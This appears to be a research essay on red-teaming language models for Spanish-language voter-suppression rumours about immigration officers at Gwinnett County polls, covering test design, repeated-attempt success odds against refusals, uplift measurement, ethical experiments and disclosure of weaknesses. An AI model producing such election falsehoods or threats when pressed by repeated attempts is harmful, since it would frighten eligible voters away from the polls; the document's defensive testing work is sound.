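Researchers can learn about private channels without joining groups under false names. They can run a tip line to which people forward suspicious messages. The messages would show what is circulating but not how common it is, since people forward what alarms them. A diary study would give a better estimate of exposure. A few hundred participants could note each day whether they had seen or heard a claim about officers at the polls, in which language, and whether it arrived as text, a picture or a voice message. They shouldn't have to hand over whole conversations, because the other people in a chat haven't agreed to take part.

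The results should determine what testers ask a model to make. If most rumours in the county arrive as voice notes, testers will learn little about the threat from testing written posts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends including images and audio, and also romanised text (a language such as Hindi typed in Latin letters), which filters may fail to recognise.

### Testing the model

For Gwinnett, local writers might produce 20 false claims and 20 true ones on similar subjects. Testers could request each claim in English, Spanish and a mixture of the two, with each version as a chat message, a script for a recorded call and a picture. That makes 180 requests for false content and 180 for true. Sending each request ten times would produce 3,600 replies. The true claims would show whether a model was refusing to produce falsehoods aimed at voters or just refusing to discuss immigration officers.

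If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Testers should report this figure as well as the average refusal rate. They should also test the model with and without any outside filter.

A model's refusals don't show how much it would help someone who gets past them. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have. In Gwinnett, testers could measure how much the model helps people who know no Spanish pass for locals. They could have these people write Spanish invitations to a neighbourhood event, some with the model and some with an ordinary translation tool, and mix the results with invitations by local Spanish speakers. Residents would then guess which invitations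 came from neighbours. This would measure imitation without producing suppression messages.

An automated grader would have to label most of the 3,600 replies. Since graders can be unreliable outside English, two Spanish-speaking readers should independently check about 400 replies. If the grader disagreed with a reader one time in ten, that sample would be enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within about three percentage points. Testers should also keep the cases where the two readers disagree with each other. A Venezuelan and a Mexican reader may differ on whether a message is threatening because people from their communities would react to it differently.

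A rough estimate suggests that repeating such a test in many languages is affordable, although cost is the usual objection. If writing and checking each of the 40 claims took two hours, and readers spent three minutes on each reply, the work would take 120 hours per language. At $50 an hour, that is $6,000 per language, or $120,000 for 20 languages, plus the cost of running the models. Finding people with the right skills may be harder than paying them. Experiments with human participants cost much more, which is a reason to limit them to the highest-priority languages.

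### Measuring fear without causing it

A survey in Gwinnett should cover whether people expect officers at their own polling place, how safe they would feel there, and whether and how they plan to vote, because questions about candidates would miss the main harm. It should record switches from in-person to mail voting, since losing a preferred way of voting is a harm even if the vote counts. It could also cover whether people have considered leaving the voter register.

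Fear was already widespread before the 2026 election. *PolitiFact Reports Fear Over ICE at Polls* cites a September poll by the University of California San Diego in which 40% of respondents, and a higher share of minorities, thought immigration officers were very or somewhat likely to appear at polling places in their area. *What's the truth behind reports of immigration agents at Florida polls?* (Young, 2026) reports that fear might already be affecting Latino voters, even though experts thought a mass deployment highly unlikely. So if half of Gwinnett's Spanish speakers said they were afraid, this alone would not show that any false message was responsible.

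The most direct experiment would show half the participants a false report of officers at the polls. Researchers shouldn't run it on naturalised citizens before an election, because it could frighten some of them out of voting and researchers might not be able to undo that effect.

They could test the remedy instead, recruiting only people who had already heard the rumour so that nobody would hear a new lie. They would give half of them a chatbot's answer and the other half a plain notice from the county election office, then compare how afraid the two groups were afterwards. The experiment would show which correction worked better, but not how much harm the rumour had done.

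It would also need fewer participants than a turnout study. For a rating scale, with *n* people in each half, the smallest detectable effect is

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

With 392 people in each half, researchers could usually detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is 0.6 points on a fear scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 3. About 800 people in total would be enough, although several counties might have to recruit together to find them.

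Another option is to use an invented county and tell participants in advance that some of what they read will be false. This is safer but would probably understate the danger, because such a warning removed the effect of a false voting time in the campus mock election.

Even after an honest debriefing, a participant told that "the report about officers at your polling place was false" may remember the officers and forget the correction. Padilla's concern about news coverage also applies to a researcher's explanation. Researchers should first try the debriefing on a few people, check the next day whether those people are more afraid, and stop if they are.

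Having a relative without legal status probably affects how a citizen reacts to this rumour, but a record of who has one could expose those relatives to arrest. Researchers can instead estimate how many participants have such a relative without learning which ones do. Each participant tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands on heads, and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the group have such a relative. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, but a yes doesn't show whether that person has such a relative.

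Matching participants to voting records should also be optional. But the people most afraid of official lists would probably decline, so the turnout estimate could miss the worst of the harm.

### What community testers have found

The largest relevant exercise is Singapore's red-teaming challenge, in which people from nine Asian countries got language models to produce stereotypes. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the results helped identify geographic, ethnic and gender biases that particular communities face. A test translated from English would probably not include prejudices between regions of one Asian country, for example.

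A smaller exercise in India shows that local people can contribute more than a list of failures. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, built a set of tests called Samiksha with help from community health workers. According to Bhatia and colleagues, the workers explained which terms people use, what stops them from getting health information, and how long they want a chatbot's answers to be. An expert in medicine or AI could write accurate questions without knowing any of this.

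Neither exercise tested manipulation. The published summaries also do not compare the participants with a team of outside experts given the same task, so it is unclear how many of these problems the experts would have missed. Testers could make that comparison for Gwinnett with little effort by asking election specialists and local residents to write separate lists of rumours, then counting the items that appear on only one list.

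A company that asks a church group to spend its evenings inventing threats against its own members is asking for skilled and unpleasant work. It should pay the group the same hourly rate as other consultants, let people stop if they want to, and support anyone the material distresses. Paying only in gift cards or publicity would also tend to exclude people with two jobs, who may hear different rumours from those the organisers hear.

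Contributors also have reason to doubt that companies will act on what they learn. Bhatia and colleagues cite Trust & Safety Foundation research, which found that distrust between technology companies and civil society groups came from infrequent contact, poor communication and a lack of follow-through. They recommend agreeing on a shared purpose and a fair process, then telling participants what changed because of their work. The recommendation is sensible, though not independent, because one of the four co-authors works for the organisation that developed this framework. A contract could require the company to report back by a set date.

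The threat model does not depend on Spanish speakers being easy to scare, although some citizens may think it does and reasonably object to the whole project as patronising. Gwinnett's Spanish speakers may be no more gullible than anyone else and still have more to lose from a rumour about immigration officers and fewer places to check it.

A threat model should also record how people already protect each other. The Texas Organizing Project was telling voters that it was safe to vote. *No major issues at the polls. But these volunteers were prepared* (Molina, 2026) reports that volunteers in Los Angeles went to polling places in case of trouble. There were no reports of major interference in the city or the state. This doesn't show that the volunteers prevented anything, but a county with such a network could correct a false report faster than one without it.

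"Spanish-dominant naturalised citizens" is still a crude category. Someone who fled Venezuela and someone who came from Mexico as a farmworker may trust different people and fear different things. The Asian American Disinformation Table makes a similar point about Asian American communities, where war, displacement and experience of other political systems shape how people treat information. Dividing 800 participants by country of origin, age and religion would leave groups too small for useful statistics, but interviews can supply some of the missing detail. If ten Venezuelans independently describe a rumour that no one else has heard, testers can add it to the test items without having to estimate its effect.

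### Publishing a map of weaknesses

A table of the false claims each model will write in each language would help developers fix the problem, but it would also help attackers exploit it. Even data that governments collect to assist voters can serve other purposes. In December 2025, a Homeland Security official emailed colleagues about a checklist for prosecuting voting offences and attached a list of local election laws requiring ballots in languages other than English. The list included Gwinnett, Cobb and DeKalb.

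*A DHS email raises new questions about the Trump administration's election plans* (Parks, Joffe-Block and Bustillo, 2026) reports that it remains unclear why officials circulated the list. The department told Groves that ICE had no plans to target polling places, and the heavily redacted email doesn't mention any. Still, naturalised citizens in Gwinnett could reasonably be wary of researchers who add their county to another list.

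The sensitive part of the test is the combination of a county, a rumour its residents believe and a prompt that gets a model to write that rumour. Hiding the county's name would achieve little, because the Section 203 list is already public. The Frontier Model Forum advises keeping high-risk test items private, reviewing results before publication and giving different people different levels of access. It also warns that prompts can leak through translators, translation software and annotation platforms. A voting rights group should not paste its collection of local rumours into a free online translator.

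Complete secrecy would mainly benefit the company whose model failed. Software researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Manipulation testers could do the same, first telling the developer, the county election office and the participating residents. The testers could then withhold the prompts but publish results by language, kind of claim and method of request, along with how often human readers disagreed.

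If testers find in September that a model readily writes threats in Spanish, the 90-day deadline will fall after the election. They might set a shorter deadline, or publish the overall failure rate immediately without explaining how to reproduce the failures. Residents who helped with the test should have a say in that decision, because they would receive the threats if an attacker learned of the weakness.
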